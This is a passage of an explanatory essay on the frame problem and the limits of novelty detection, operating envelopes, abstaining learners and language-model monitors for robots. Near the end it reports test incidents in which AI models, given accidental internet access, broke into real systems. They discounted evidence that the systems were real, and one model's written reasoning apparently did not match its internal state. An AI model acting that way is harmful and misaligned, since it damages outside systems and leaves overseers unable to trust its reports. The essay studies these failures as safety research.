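Wheeler recognises that couplings of this kind don't explain how people and animals adapt to an open-ended range of new contexts. To explain that, he proposes "continuous reciprocal causation", in which many parts of a system constantly change one another's roles. His example is a type of artificial neural network called a GasNet. Its units send signals along connections, as in other networks, but they can also release a simulated gas that spreads and changes how nearby units respond. Those units' activity may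 then release more gas. So a small network can reorganise itself as it runs, without a central component that selects the right organisation.

In the terms philosophers use for regresses, this is closer to a web whose parts support one another than to a chain with a first link. But there is little evidence that it can handle new contexts. Researchers had used GasNets to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, and Wheeler himself calls the evidence "far from decisive". He also says that selection or learning would have to tune such a system appropriately. A network that can reorganise itself in many ways may still reorganise itself wrongly when it meets wet cement, and it could be tuned only on situations that have already occurred.

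### Signs of damage

The cricket's mechanism works because natural selection shaped it, so evolution may be where the regress stops. The immune system is an example closer to novelty detection. On the traditional account, it learns which substances belong to the body and attacks those that don't.

The immunologist Polly Matzinger challenged this account in the 1990s with the danger model, which holds that the immune system responds to signs of damage and not to foreignness as such. The body constantly meets harmless foreign things, including new foods, gut bacteria and, during pregnancy, a fetus that has half its genes from someone else. Many cells die in an orderly way every day, normally without causing alarm, but injured cells release substances that alert nearby immune cells, which then help start an attack.

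Vaccines provide some evidence for this. A purified foreign protein often produces only a weak response, so manufacturers commonly add an adjuvant, such as an aluminium salt, to stimulate the immune system. Some alarm substances are also known, such as ATP, a molecule cells use to carry energy. Large amounts of ATP outside cells can alert the immune system to damage.

Critics point out that the immune system also recognises some invaders directly. Many immune cells have receptors for molecules typical of bacteria, and those molecules can set off a response even when no tissue is damaged. The danger model also has difficulty explaining transplants. A surgeon causes similar damage when grafting a patient's own skin and when grafting a stranger's, but without treatment the patient normally rejects only the stranger's. Damage may therefore help determine when an attack starts, while foreignness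 still helps determine its target. Supporters of the danger model can count bacterial molecules as danger signals too, but each signal they add makes the model harder to test.

Either way, no regress arises, because the receptors came from natural selection and not from a further receptor.

Computer scientists have used both accounts to design artificial immune systems, which are programs that detect problems such as intrusions into a computer network. Programs that use a method called negative selection are novelty detectors. They generate random patterns, discard those that match normal activity, and raise an alarm when later activity matches one of the rest. Programs based on the danger model also detect signs of harm, such as a burst of error messages, and link them to whatever was active at the time. But a network has no evolutionary history to determine which signals indicate harm,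 so designers have to choose them.

For the delivery robot, signs of harm might be a straining motor, a sudden tilt or a rise in temperature. A robot that stopped only for these would have an advantage over one with a novelty detector, because it would drive past a harmless street market even if it had never encountered one. But it would stop in wet cement only when its wheels began to drag, after it had already damaged the pavement, and it wouldn't stop for a police operation that left it unharmed.

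A body can survive losing some cells before it responds to an infection. Similarly, a company with 500 robots could let one get stuck in cement and then warn the other 499. This is sensible when the first harm is small and the people in charge can contain further harm, but nobody should use it to find out which situations are dangerous to pedestrians.

### An operating envelope

The simplest way to end the regress is for designers to decide the conditions in which the robot may operate, and to stop it in all others. The permitted conditions are called an operating envelope. For a delivery robot, they might include mapped pavements, daylight, temperatures between 0 and 35 °C, slopes of less than 10% and a working connection. Developers of driverless cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain.

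An envelope ends the regress because the designers decide where its limits lie. They don't claim that everything outside it is dangerous, so they don't need another detector to confirm that. They may have chosen badly, but the robot can apply their choice without judging what is relevant. Designers settle a similar question in the same way when they pick a hypothesis class for a learning system. An envelope also covers some situations that nobody has foreseen. For example, the robot stops if an unforeseen fire or burst pipe pushes the temperature above 35 °C.

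But the robot stops only for conditions listed in the envelope. Wet cement on a mapped pavement on a mild, bright day is within the limits above. The designers could add a limit on how shiny the ground can be, but other unmeasured differences would remain.

Each added limit also reduces the time a robot can work. Suppose that every condition is within its limits 98% of the time, independently of the others. A robot with ten conditions can then work 82% of the time, and one with thirty only 55%. Real conditions aren't independent, since rain tends to bring several problems at once, but designers who try to measure everything will still end up with a robot that can seldom work.

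Limits on separate conditions can also miss dangerous combinations. Light rain, fallen leaves and a moderate slope may each be acceptable but together make the robot slide. If an envelope has ten conditions, each with five permitted levels, it allows 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. A company that tested a different combination on each of 100,000 trips would cover about 1% of them. The designers can write extra limits for combinations they know to be dangerous, but those limits are another list of stop conditions.

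Finally, the robot must be able to tell whether it is inside the envelope. A thermometer is enough for the temperature limit. If the designers add "no police operations", the robot needs some way to recognise a police operation, and the designers must again choose which features it should use. A person could instead close the street on the robot's map as soon as the police report an incident, which would work well if the report came before the robot reached the street.

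Wheeler thinks the frame problem is only a nuisance in a closed world, where there are few contexts and the relevant factors are fixed. This suggests that an envelope is best used to keep a robot in places that really are nearly closed, such as a warehouse. A city pavement doesn't become a closed world just because a company sets limits on the conditions it measures there.

### Is a good enough boundary enough?

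All these stopping points leave something out, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott didn't consider this a serious objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that people make mistakes too. A novice chess player often fails to foresee the result of a move, even though all the necessary information is on the board. The theory of bounded rationality allows for such mistakes because it measures a reasoner against what is possible with limited time and computing power. By that standard, a machine with a sensible limit on what it considers isn't necessarily less rational than a person.

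McDermott also described how most AI programs of the time set that limit. Under his "sleeping dog" strategy, a program updates the facts that an action directly changes and leaves the rest alone. This is fast and usually good enough, but a robot that moved a teacup would sometimes lose track of a spoon in it.

Fodor's reply, that human fallibility doesn't show where to draw the boundary, is also Wheeler's main objection to bounded rationality. Wheeler considers shortcuts people might use, such as ignoring features all the options share, forgetting some information, or deciding that something isn't worth finding out. If people have to judge when a shortcut is appropriate, they still need a sense of context. If they use it everywhere, it reduces how much they have to consider, but there is no reason to expect that what it leaves out will be irrelevant.

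Fodor and Wheeler are right that a boundary needs some source of relevance to be better than arbitrary. But engineers can find a useful boundary by trial and error, without a theory of relevance. They need only recorded trips and a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the earlier set of fourteen trips, a threshold of 2.5 gave three false alarms and no misses, while a threshold of 5.5 gave one false alarm and one miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 3 and 11, so the lower threshold is better. If both errors are equally bad, the totals are 3 and 2, so the higher threshold is better.

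This supports McDermott when future trips are much like the recorded ones. It doesn't help with a danger absent from the records, because the engineers have no errors from it to count. McDermott's comparison with people is also less reassuring in that case. Dreyfus's bettor may overlook the goldenrod at first but can see its importance when somebody mentions it. A detector without a feature for wet cement will keep missing it until somebody changes the detector.

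### Which conclusions survive?

Each stopping point has different effects on the three conclusions that people might draw from the regress argument.

| Stopping point | Endless regress | Relocation of the problem to the choice of features | Practical dilemma of too many false alarms or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Defeated | Survives for dangers without a useful precedent | Weaker for familiar dangers |
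| Evolution | Defeated | Survives, because designers must choose a machine's danger signals | Weaker where early harm is small and easy to detect |
| Operating envelope | Defeated | Survives outside nearly closed settings | Defeated in some closed settings, but unmeasured dangers remain elsewhere |

The regress is endless only if suitable features must always come from another detector. One counterexample is enough to refute that assumption, and the cricket is one that doesn't depend on controversial claims about human understanding. The operating envelope is another, and engineers can build it. Dreyfus's account is the least certain of the three as a mechanism, but someone who rejects Freeman's model can still accept Ryle's point that skilled action has to start without a prior rule.

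The relocation argument is much harder to refute. Experience, natural selection and designers can all supply features without a further detector, but those features reflect dangers that people have met, their ancestors survived or designers considered. The features may also work for some new dangers, as a microphone does, but none of the three sources ensures that they will work for all.

The practical dilemma depends on how much harm the remaining gaps allow. A company can shrink these gaps by combining the approaches. For example, a robot might stop for a straining motor even when it is inside its envelope and has no record of similar trouble. But all three approaches could still fail to stop the robot for a police operation, if the operation took place on a permitted street in good weather, resembled nothing in the robot's experience and did the robot no harm. A noise limit would stop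 the robot once the officers set off a flashbang, but might not while they were quietly surrounding a house.

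## Can an alarm be tied to what would change the decision?

Designers can tie an alarm to the decision if they can write down a set of possible rules for acting that includes the right one. The system then asks for help only when rules that fit all the past evidence call for different actions. The system ignores harmless novelties without anyone labeling them, but it also misses any danger that none of the rules takes into account.

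### A crane that asks only between 3 and 7 tonnes

Suppose an automated crane has a record of grey loads. All those up to 3 tonnes were safe to lift, and all those of 7 tonnes or more were unsafe. The designers assume that loads are safe up to some limit θ and unsafe above it. Their hypothesis class contains one rule for each value of θ. The rules that fit the record have θ of at least 3 and below 7, and they disagree only about loads between 3 and 7 tonnes. Learning theorists call this range the disagreement region.

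At 5 tonnes, some of the remaining rules allow the lift and others forbid it, so the crane refers the decision to a person. If the person answers "safe", the range where the rules disagree shrinks to loads between 5 and 7 tonnes. A detector that scored distance from past loads would raise an alarm at 100 tonnes, which is far outside the record. This crane rejects the load without an alarm, because every remaining rule forbids it. A green load raises no alarm either, because none of the rules depend on colour.

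Suppose a supplier paints drums yellow when their contents slosh, which makes them unsafe above 1 tonne. The crane lifts a 2-tonne yellow drum without asking. The designers could have prevented this by allowing for the possibility that each colour has its own limit, but then the crane would also ask about harmless green loads.

| Next load | One limit for all colours | A separate limit for each colour |
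|---|---|---|
| Grey, 2 tonnes | Lifts | Lifts |
| Grey, 5 tonnes | Asks | Asks |
| Grey, 100 tonnes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Green, 2 tonnes, harmless | Lifts | Asks |
| Yellow, 2 tonnes, dangerous | Lifts | Asks |

The crane distinguishes novelties that matter from those that don't, but only among differences that its rules can express.

### Never wrong, but allowed not to know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework, usually shortened to KWIK, for learners of this kind. The learner must never give a wrong answer, but it may say "I don't know" and then find out the right one. The aim is to limit the number of times it says "I don't know", whatever order the cases come in.

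If the crane weighs loads to the nearest 100 kilograms, 40 rules fit the record, with limits of 3.0, 3.1 and so on up to 6.9 tonnes. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so there can be at most 39 questions. There would be 39 if the loads arrived in the order 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and so on, and each proved safe. If the limit could be any number, an unlucky sequence of loads could make the questions go on forever.

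Allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of questions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a relaxed version of KWIK that permits a fixed number of mistakes. Suppose the crane may make one mistake and always learns the right answer afterwards. It asks only when either answer would eliminate at least seven rules, which can happen at most four times. Otherwise it follows the majority of the remaining rules. If the majority is wrong, at most six rules are left, and the crane needs at most five more questions to find the right one. The worst case falls from 39 questions to nine, but the crane may drop a load.

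A learner that must never be wrong cannot do better than to ask throughout the disagreement region, since any answer it gave there would be wrong under one of the remaining rules. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits this result to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who called the approach perfect selective classification. The largest share of cases that such a learner can answer is

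1 − P(disagreement region),

where P is the probability that a new case falls in the region. If a tenth of all loads weigh between 3 and 7 tonnes, the crane can answer for 90% of them.

The crane asks much less often when loads arrive in random order. Load t falls in the disagreement region only if it is the heaviest safe load or the lightest unsafe one so far, which has a probability of at most 2/t. Adding up these probabilities shows that the crane asks, on average, at most about 14 questions in the first 1,000 loads and 28 in the first million, even if it starts with no record.

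The 2 in this calculation is the "star number" of the crane's rules. It is the size of the largest set of cases in which, starting from some rule, switching to another rule could change the answer for any one case and no others in the set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that a learner that is never wrong needs at most about s log T questions on T random cases, where s is the star number. If s is infinite, no such guarantee holds for every distribution of cases. On the circular path with one loose slab, any slab could be the loose one without affecting the rest, so the star number is at least the number of slabs. A robot there would have to ask at every slab it had not crossed until it found the loose one.

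The bound holds even when someone adds extra cases to the sequence to confuse the learner, although it counts only questions about the random cases. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) adds a setting that lets the learner ask fewer of these questions in exchange for more mistakes. As in the example with one permitted mistake, the learner answers when a mistake would at least eliminate many rules.

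### Test cases from anywhere

A crane may also move to a port where the loads are quite different and nobody answers questions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for this situation that holds wherever the new cases come from. The learner has n labelled training cases and n unlabelled new ones. It outputs a rule and a set of cases to use it on, and rejects all others.

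Their algorithm, Rejectron, first picks a rule that fits the training cases. It then looks for another rule in the class that fits them equally well but gives different answers on more than a share ε of the new cases. It rejects every case on which the two rules differ, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. If the class has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final rule is wrong on at most 2ε of future cases from the new source, and the algorithm rejects at most ε of future cases from the old one, where

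ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

The crane's rules have VC dimension 1. At 95% confidence, ε is about 9.4% with 10,000 cases of each kind and 1.1% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes of rules no algorithm can do much better.

The guarantee limits the rate of errors, so a few dangerous cases can get through. Suppose Rejectron starts with a limit of 5 tonnes and ε is 1%. Of 1,000 new loads, 200 weigh between 5 and 7 tonnes and four weigh between 3 and 5. A rule with a limit just under 7 gives different answers from the 5-tonne rule for the 200, so the algorithm rejects them. A rule with a limit of 3 differs from the 5-tonne rule on only four loads, or 0.4%, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops. The crane lifts those four loads, all of which could be unsafe.

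The share of cases rejected at the new port is at most the share rejected at the old port plus the total variation distance between the two ports' cases, which runs from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.05 and the crane rejects 1% of old loads, it rejects at most 6% of new ones. If the ports have nothing in common, the distance is 1 and the rule gives no useful limit.

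The theorem also assumes that the right rule belongs to the class and is the same at both ports. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of cases at each port, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below some multiple of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%, so a slightly wrong class can weaken the guarantee considerably.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best rule in a class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found faster algorithms by letting the learner reject a whole batch of new cases. If the learner accepts, with high probability its rule is wrong on at most a share ε of cases from the new source. It must accept with high probability if the new source is identical to the old one, but the paper's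 definition doesn't limit how often it may reject harmless changes.

One of their methods learns the rule very precisely and then checks how many new cases fall where the remaining candidate rules give different answers. Another compares the old and new averages of the features, their squares and their products. If these match closely enough, a rule that is close to the right one on old cases is also close to it on new ones. The second method is more like an ordinary novelty detector, because a batch of harmless green loads can fail the check if colour is one of the features.

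Their guarantee for an imperfect class depends on λ, the smallest total of old and new error rates that any single rule in the class achieves. The learner's error is at most a multiple of λ, plus ε, and they proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose each rule in the class sets a single weight limit for all colours, and a tenth of the loads at the new port are yellow drums of 2 tonnes. A limit low enough to exclude the drums would also forbid many safe grey loads, so λ could be about 10%. Nobody can calculate λ without labels for the new loads, so the crane could accept the batch without any warning that its guarantee had become almost worthless.

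Later work has extended the approach. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for some simple neural networks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm that rejects whole batches can be converted into one that rejects single cases. If an algorithm rejects a batch of m cases, it can tell the old source from the new one, so it can tell single cases apart slightly better than chance. The conversion strengthens this weak ability until the algorithm can pick out regions that are much more common in the new source, and it then rejects only the cases in those regions.

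This equivalence also implies that, when designers know nothing about the distribution of their training cases, both tasks are at least as hard as a problem that has been open for decades. This holds even for rules that draw a straight line between safe and unsafe cases. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose cases and ask about them before it receives the new batch. For a crane, engineers would assess selected loads in advance.

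Older guarantees for imperfect classes allow the learner's error to be several times the best possible, even when nothing has changed between training and use. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) sets a stricter standard that removes this slack, and a learner can work towards it without labels for the new cases.

### An agent that expects the worst

Designers cannot list every bad outcome for an agent that acts repeatedly and whose actions affect what happens next. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this problem with an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe.

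The agent starts with a set of world-models that each predict its observations and rewards, and it updates each model's weight as evidence comes in. At every step, it selects models from the largest weight down until their weights add up to more than β, a number slightly below 1. A plan's worst-case value is the lowest expected reward that any selected model gives it, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights. The mentor takes over if the drawn models predict that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

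The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. Suppose the collection includes a "doom" model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts no reward ever again afterwards. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can favour the true model over the doom model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the doom model and avoids causing E. If w is the doom model's initial weight, then

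P(the agent causes E before the mentor does) ≤ (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million and the designers want this probability to be at most 1%, they need 1 − β to be at most one in 100 million. They don't have to describe E or know that it is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero over time, though they give no rate.

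The theorem assumes that the true model is in the collection. This assumption is very mild, because the collection can include essentially every model that a computer could run. No designer has to decide that colour matters, because some of the models will use colour. This seriously challenges the regress argument's third premise, that nobody can fix the relevant features in advance.

But the models' weights still determine which novelties trigger the alarm. Any action is unprecedented under some description. For example, a model might match the truth until the agent's 10,000th action and predict no reward from then on. If that model's weight exceeds 1 − β, the agent hands its 10,000th action to the mentor, although nothing is unusual about it. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" raises the same difficulty, using a description that contains an arbitrary date. Designers can give complicated models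 less weight, which reduces such false alarms but also weakens the protection against dangers that are complicated to describe.

The event must also be something a program could recognise from the agent's actions and observations. If the crane has no colour camera, the theorem does not cover "lifting a yellow drum". Finally, the collection of models is so large that nobody can run the agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves similar results for a related agent, which does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. The agent's total reward falls short of its best mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than time. The paper leaves to future work any version that a computer could run.

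### Asking when nothing similar has come up

An agent that learns only by trying things cannot avoid irreversible mistakes. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent disaster, the agent cannot tell which is which. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor instead, and measure how much more likely the agent is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe over T steps.

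They first proved that an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so the agent can't learn from an answer in one section what to do in the others.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks 1,000 times. It has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses there and takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. If each wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

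The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call the second condition local generalization. Suppose the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′. The condition is that this changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

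where L is a fixed number. The agent mostly follows a policy that it learns from the mentor's answers. It asks for help when it has no record of the mentor taking the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. This ties the alarm partly to the decision, because a nearby precedent counts only if it supports the same action.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. With n features, both the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor grow roughly as

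T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This grows more slowly than T, so the share of steps with a question approaches zero. The approach is very slow when there are many features. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Features | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10⁴⁰⁰⁴ |

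If 500 delivery robots each check their surroundings every ten seconds and learn together, they take a million steps in under six hours. With two features, that would mean about 100,000 questions, which would take more than 800 hours to answer at thirty seconds each. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent that started with a large set of examples could need far fewer questions. But a detector that uses the features of a neural network may have a thousand of them, and the bound is then of no practical use.

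The distance measure is a bigger problem for critics of the regress argument. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would violate local generalization. They say, correctly, that the two spots would be dissimilar under a more nuanced description, but someone could build that description only if they already knew about the jump. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, and they compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which is still a major open problem.

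The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgment. If the mentor would drive into wet cement, the agent may learn to do the same. The mentor must answer before the agent acts, which Waymo's remote workers could not always do during the San Francisco power cut. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. This agent can learn cautiously when situations resemble earlier ones, but if none do, it has no safe way to learn which actions are beneficial.

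### Do the assumptions answer the regress argument?

The regress can end in these systems, as it can with learned skills and evolved danger signals, because no second detector has to confirm that a disagreement among the crane's rules matters.

They also weaken the third premise. The crane's designers don't have to know whether colour matters, as long as they include rules that use it, because the answers to the crane's questions will show whether it does. Including every property that might matter is easier than identifying the ones that do, but the crane then has to ask more questions. Suppose the designers record ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether a load is wet, and allow a separate limit for each of the 1,024 combinations. If all combinations are equally common, the crane asks about 14,000 questions in its first million loads instead of 28. With twenty properties, there are more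 combinations than loads, and the crane asks about most of the loads.

The practical difficulty is therefore choosing how large to make the class. A small class may leave out the danger, while a large one produces too many questions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies agents that imitate an expert and hand over when they are unsure, similarly argues that a guarantee under arbitrary change must either assume some structure or let the learner decline to act in some situations.

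The second premise, that a detector cannot register differences its features leave out, still holds for all these systems. A crane without a colour camera cannot detect a difference in colour, however many rules it has. Rules can also agree and still be wrong. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) describes a method that answers only when the known labels, together with a limit on how quickly scores can change between similar cases, leave a single possible answer. It often makes few mistakes on the cases it answers, but the paper leaves more realistic assumptions linking agreement to correctness for future work.

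The mathematics does turn a vague worry about relevance into assumptions that evidence can contradict.

| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The right rule is in the class | A record that no rule fits, such as a safe load of 3 tonnes and an unsafe one of 2 |
| The mentor is competent and available | Accidents under the mentor's control, or questions without a timely answer |
| Similar situations call for similar actions | Two situations with the same readings, of which only one is safe |

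If the crane dropped even one yellow drum, that would show that a single limit is wrong. On the toy delivery robot's original two features, wet cement and a quiet dry street have the same readings, so the distance between them is zero and no value of L can account for the difference in risk. In both cases, the evidence could come from an accident.

An operator can look for such evidence earlier by having someone check a random sample of the cases that the system did not refer to a person. As with labelling alarms, this takes many checks when the danger is rare. If a danger occurs once in 100,000 lifts, the sample needs about 300,000 lifts to have a 95% chance of including it. The person checking would also have to notice the danger, which with a yellow drum requires knowing something that the crane's designers did not.

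## Can a large pretrained model supply the sense of relevance?

A large language model can often pick out what matters in an unfamiliar scene without being given a list of relevant features. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and often images, before anybody chooses a particular task for it. It has probably learned from this that liquids slosh, that cement takes time to set and that a robot doesn't belong at a funeral. The third premise of the regress argument is that nobody can fix the relevant features in advance, and the direct reply is that designers who use such a model no longer have to. But the model can judge only the information it receives, and it sometimes gives too little weight to the information that matters.

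Researchers have used large pretrained models to build alarms in two ways. Some describe the scene to a language model and ask whether anything in it matters to the task. Others use mechanistic anomaly detection, which examines a model's internal workings and raises an alarm when its output has unusual causes.

### Traffic lights on a truck

A Tesla once followed a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights coming towards it. The car's object detector was arguably right, since they were traffic lights. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call this a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar objects would miss it.

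Twice a second, an object detector in their monitor labelled the camera image with phrases from a list the researchers had written. The phrases paired objects with settings such as "near the road". A program inserted these phrases into a standard prompt, and a language model then reasoned about the objects and answered whether any might cause unsafe or unexpected driving. If the prompt mentions a traffic light on a truck, the model can work out that the light is cargo.

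The researchers tested the monitor in a driving simulator. The 50 anomalies were traffic lights on trucks, stop signs pictured on billboards, and strange objects in the next lane, such as an elephant. They compared the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the object detector is.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms on ordinary observations |
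|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, given correct descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The language model caught almost twice as many anomalies as the Mahalanobis distance at about the same false-alarm rate. The scoring was generous, because a single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as catching it. The false alarms would also have made the monitor unusable on a real road. At two observations a second, a rate of 22% means about 26 false alarms a minute, and even 8% means about ten.

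Most of the errors came from the descriptions. In one case the object detector labelled a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. The model's sense of relevance was therefore better than the information it had, as we would expect from the regress argument's second premise. The researchers' list of phrases was itself a choice of features. If the delivery robot's list has no phrase for wet cement, the description will read "pavement", and the language model will have no basis for flagging a problem. Many newer models take images directly, so they don't need the list, but they are still limited by what the camera can capture.

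Descriptions can also mislead a model about what looks alike. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The language model did not flag a light brown fedora as confusing next to an orange bowl, because the names of the colours differ. Overall, though, it flagged 86% of the objects that people judged confusing and 16% of those they judged harmless, whereas a conventional novelty detector flagged 51% and 24%.

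### A fast comparison and a slow judgement

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) divides the job between a novelty detector and a larger language model. The detector converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the most similar scenes in the robot's past and raises an alarm if the new scene matches them less well than 95% of the past scenes match one another. The larger model then decides whether the robot should carry on or fall back on a safe alternative, such as landing in a field.

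Relevance matters in the second step. For a simulated air taxi, a nearby fighter jet and an aeroplane on a known flight path were both anomalies, but only the fighter jet called for a fallback. The researchers compared several judges.

| Judge | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies that caused a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
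| GPT-3.5, after reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, after reasoning | 89% | 10% |

These models are several generations old, so the rates can't be used to judge what a current model can do. But they do show that a general model can remove a kind of false alarm that better sensors cannot. Suppose a delivery robot meets 100 harmless novelties, such as street markets, for every dangerous one, and its novelty detector flags them all. About 1% of its alarms are then real. A model with the rates in the last row would dismiss 90 of the harmless ones and keep the dangerous one 89% of the time, so about 8% of the remaining alarms would be real, up from 1%.

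The judge also needs time to reason and reply. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average, during which a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 47 metres. Sinha and colleagues therefore programmed the drone to keep its fallbacks within reach after an alarm, which generally makes it slow down. In 500 simulated scenarios that allowed 1.5 seconds for the reply, the drone always reached the fallback the judge chose. A planner that ignored the delay reached it in only 23%.

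The weak point is that the judge evaluates only the scenes that the novelty detector flags. If the detector catches 80% of dangerous scenes and the judge recognises 89% of those, the robot responds to only 71% of dangerous scenes. The detector also still depends on a baseline, and it can fail to separate scenes with similar meanings. For the air taxi, for example, a single bird was normal and a swarming flock was an anomaly, but descriptions of the two are similar.

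### A written test of the frame problem

In all these experiments, the judge received a short description that already left out most of the scene. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, went further and gave language models a list of ten facts, including a broken-down car, a block of flats that could collapse at any moment and mimosa in flower in a park. Acting as a city guide for somebody who wanted to walk to the library, the model had to say which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. It then had to revise the route to account for a closed path and a request to continue to a museum by train.

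Oka tested 13 models, one a compressed version of another, and ran each five times. Answers could earn up to 60 points for qualities such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 and its GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 44.6, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 41.0. The best small open model averaged 28.0, and another scored zero in every run.

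This is some evidence that large models can separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and models have improved a great deal since. But the test is a weak measure of the frame problem. Dennett's robot R2D1 failed because it had to go through thousands of implications, whereas in this test somebody had already reduced the city to ten facts. The prompt also contained no map, so nobody could check whether a suggested route was any good. And GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own.

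A written test of this kind can show that a model can say which of the facts it is given matter. It doesn't show that a robot using the model would notice a leaning building that nobody had mentioned, or change course if it did. People also disagree about what success in such tests means. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), some people attribute these models' performance to humanlike capacities, and others to shallow pattern matching. An operator can ignore this dispute when dangers are familiar, as long as the robot stops in the right places. The dispute matters more for unforeseen dangers, because shallow patterns may not extend to them.

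### When a model discounts the evidence

A model may also have the evidence it needs, be able to interpret it, and still carry on. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in tests of hacking ability. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems outside the tests. They encountered many signs that these systems were real.

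One model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers then showed fresh copies of the same model single results from the incident, without the preceding events. The fresh copies were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system. The model could therefore interpret the cues, but it had not done so while pursuing the task.

The researchers also re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, a model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded it was a complete replica. A third model correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it.

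In terms of the frame problem, these models had the relevant facts but didn't give them the right weight. Anthropic instead describes the fault as recklessness and reasoning biased in favour of continuing the task. Its studies of the first model's internal activity gave weak evidence that what the model wrote did not always match its internal state. So it isn't clear whether that model failed to treat the evidence as relevant, or treated it as relevant and continued anyway. Either way, a stop condition that relied on the model's own judgement would have failed.

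The problem seems to be getting smaller. In a simulated version of the first incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These figures may not carry over to real incidents, because the newer models always stated first, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

Small models can have trouble earlier, in recognising that something is wrong. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) made a tool fail occasionally while three small open models were using it. The models differed in whether they recognised the same failure as abnormal, mainly when nobody had prompted them to look for one. A designer who asks "is anything wrong here?" therefore supplies part of the sense of relevance, because the question directs the model's attention.

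### The normal reason for an output

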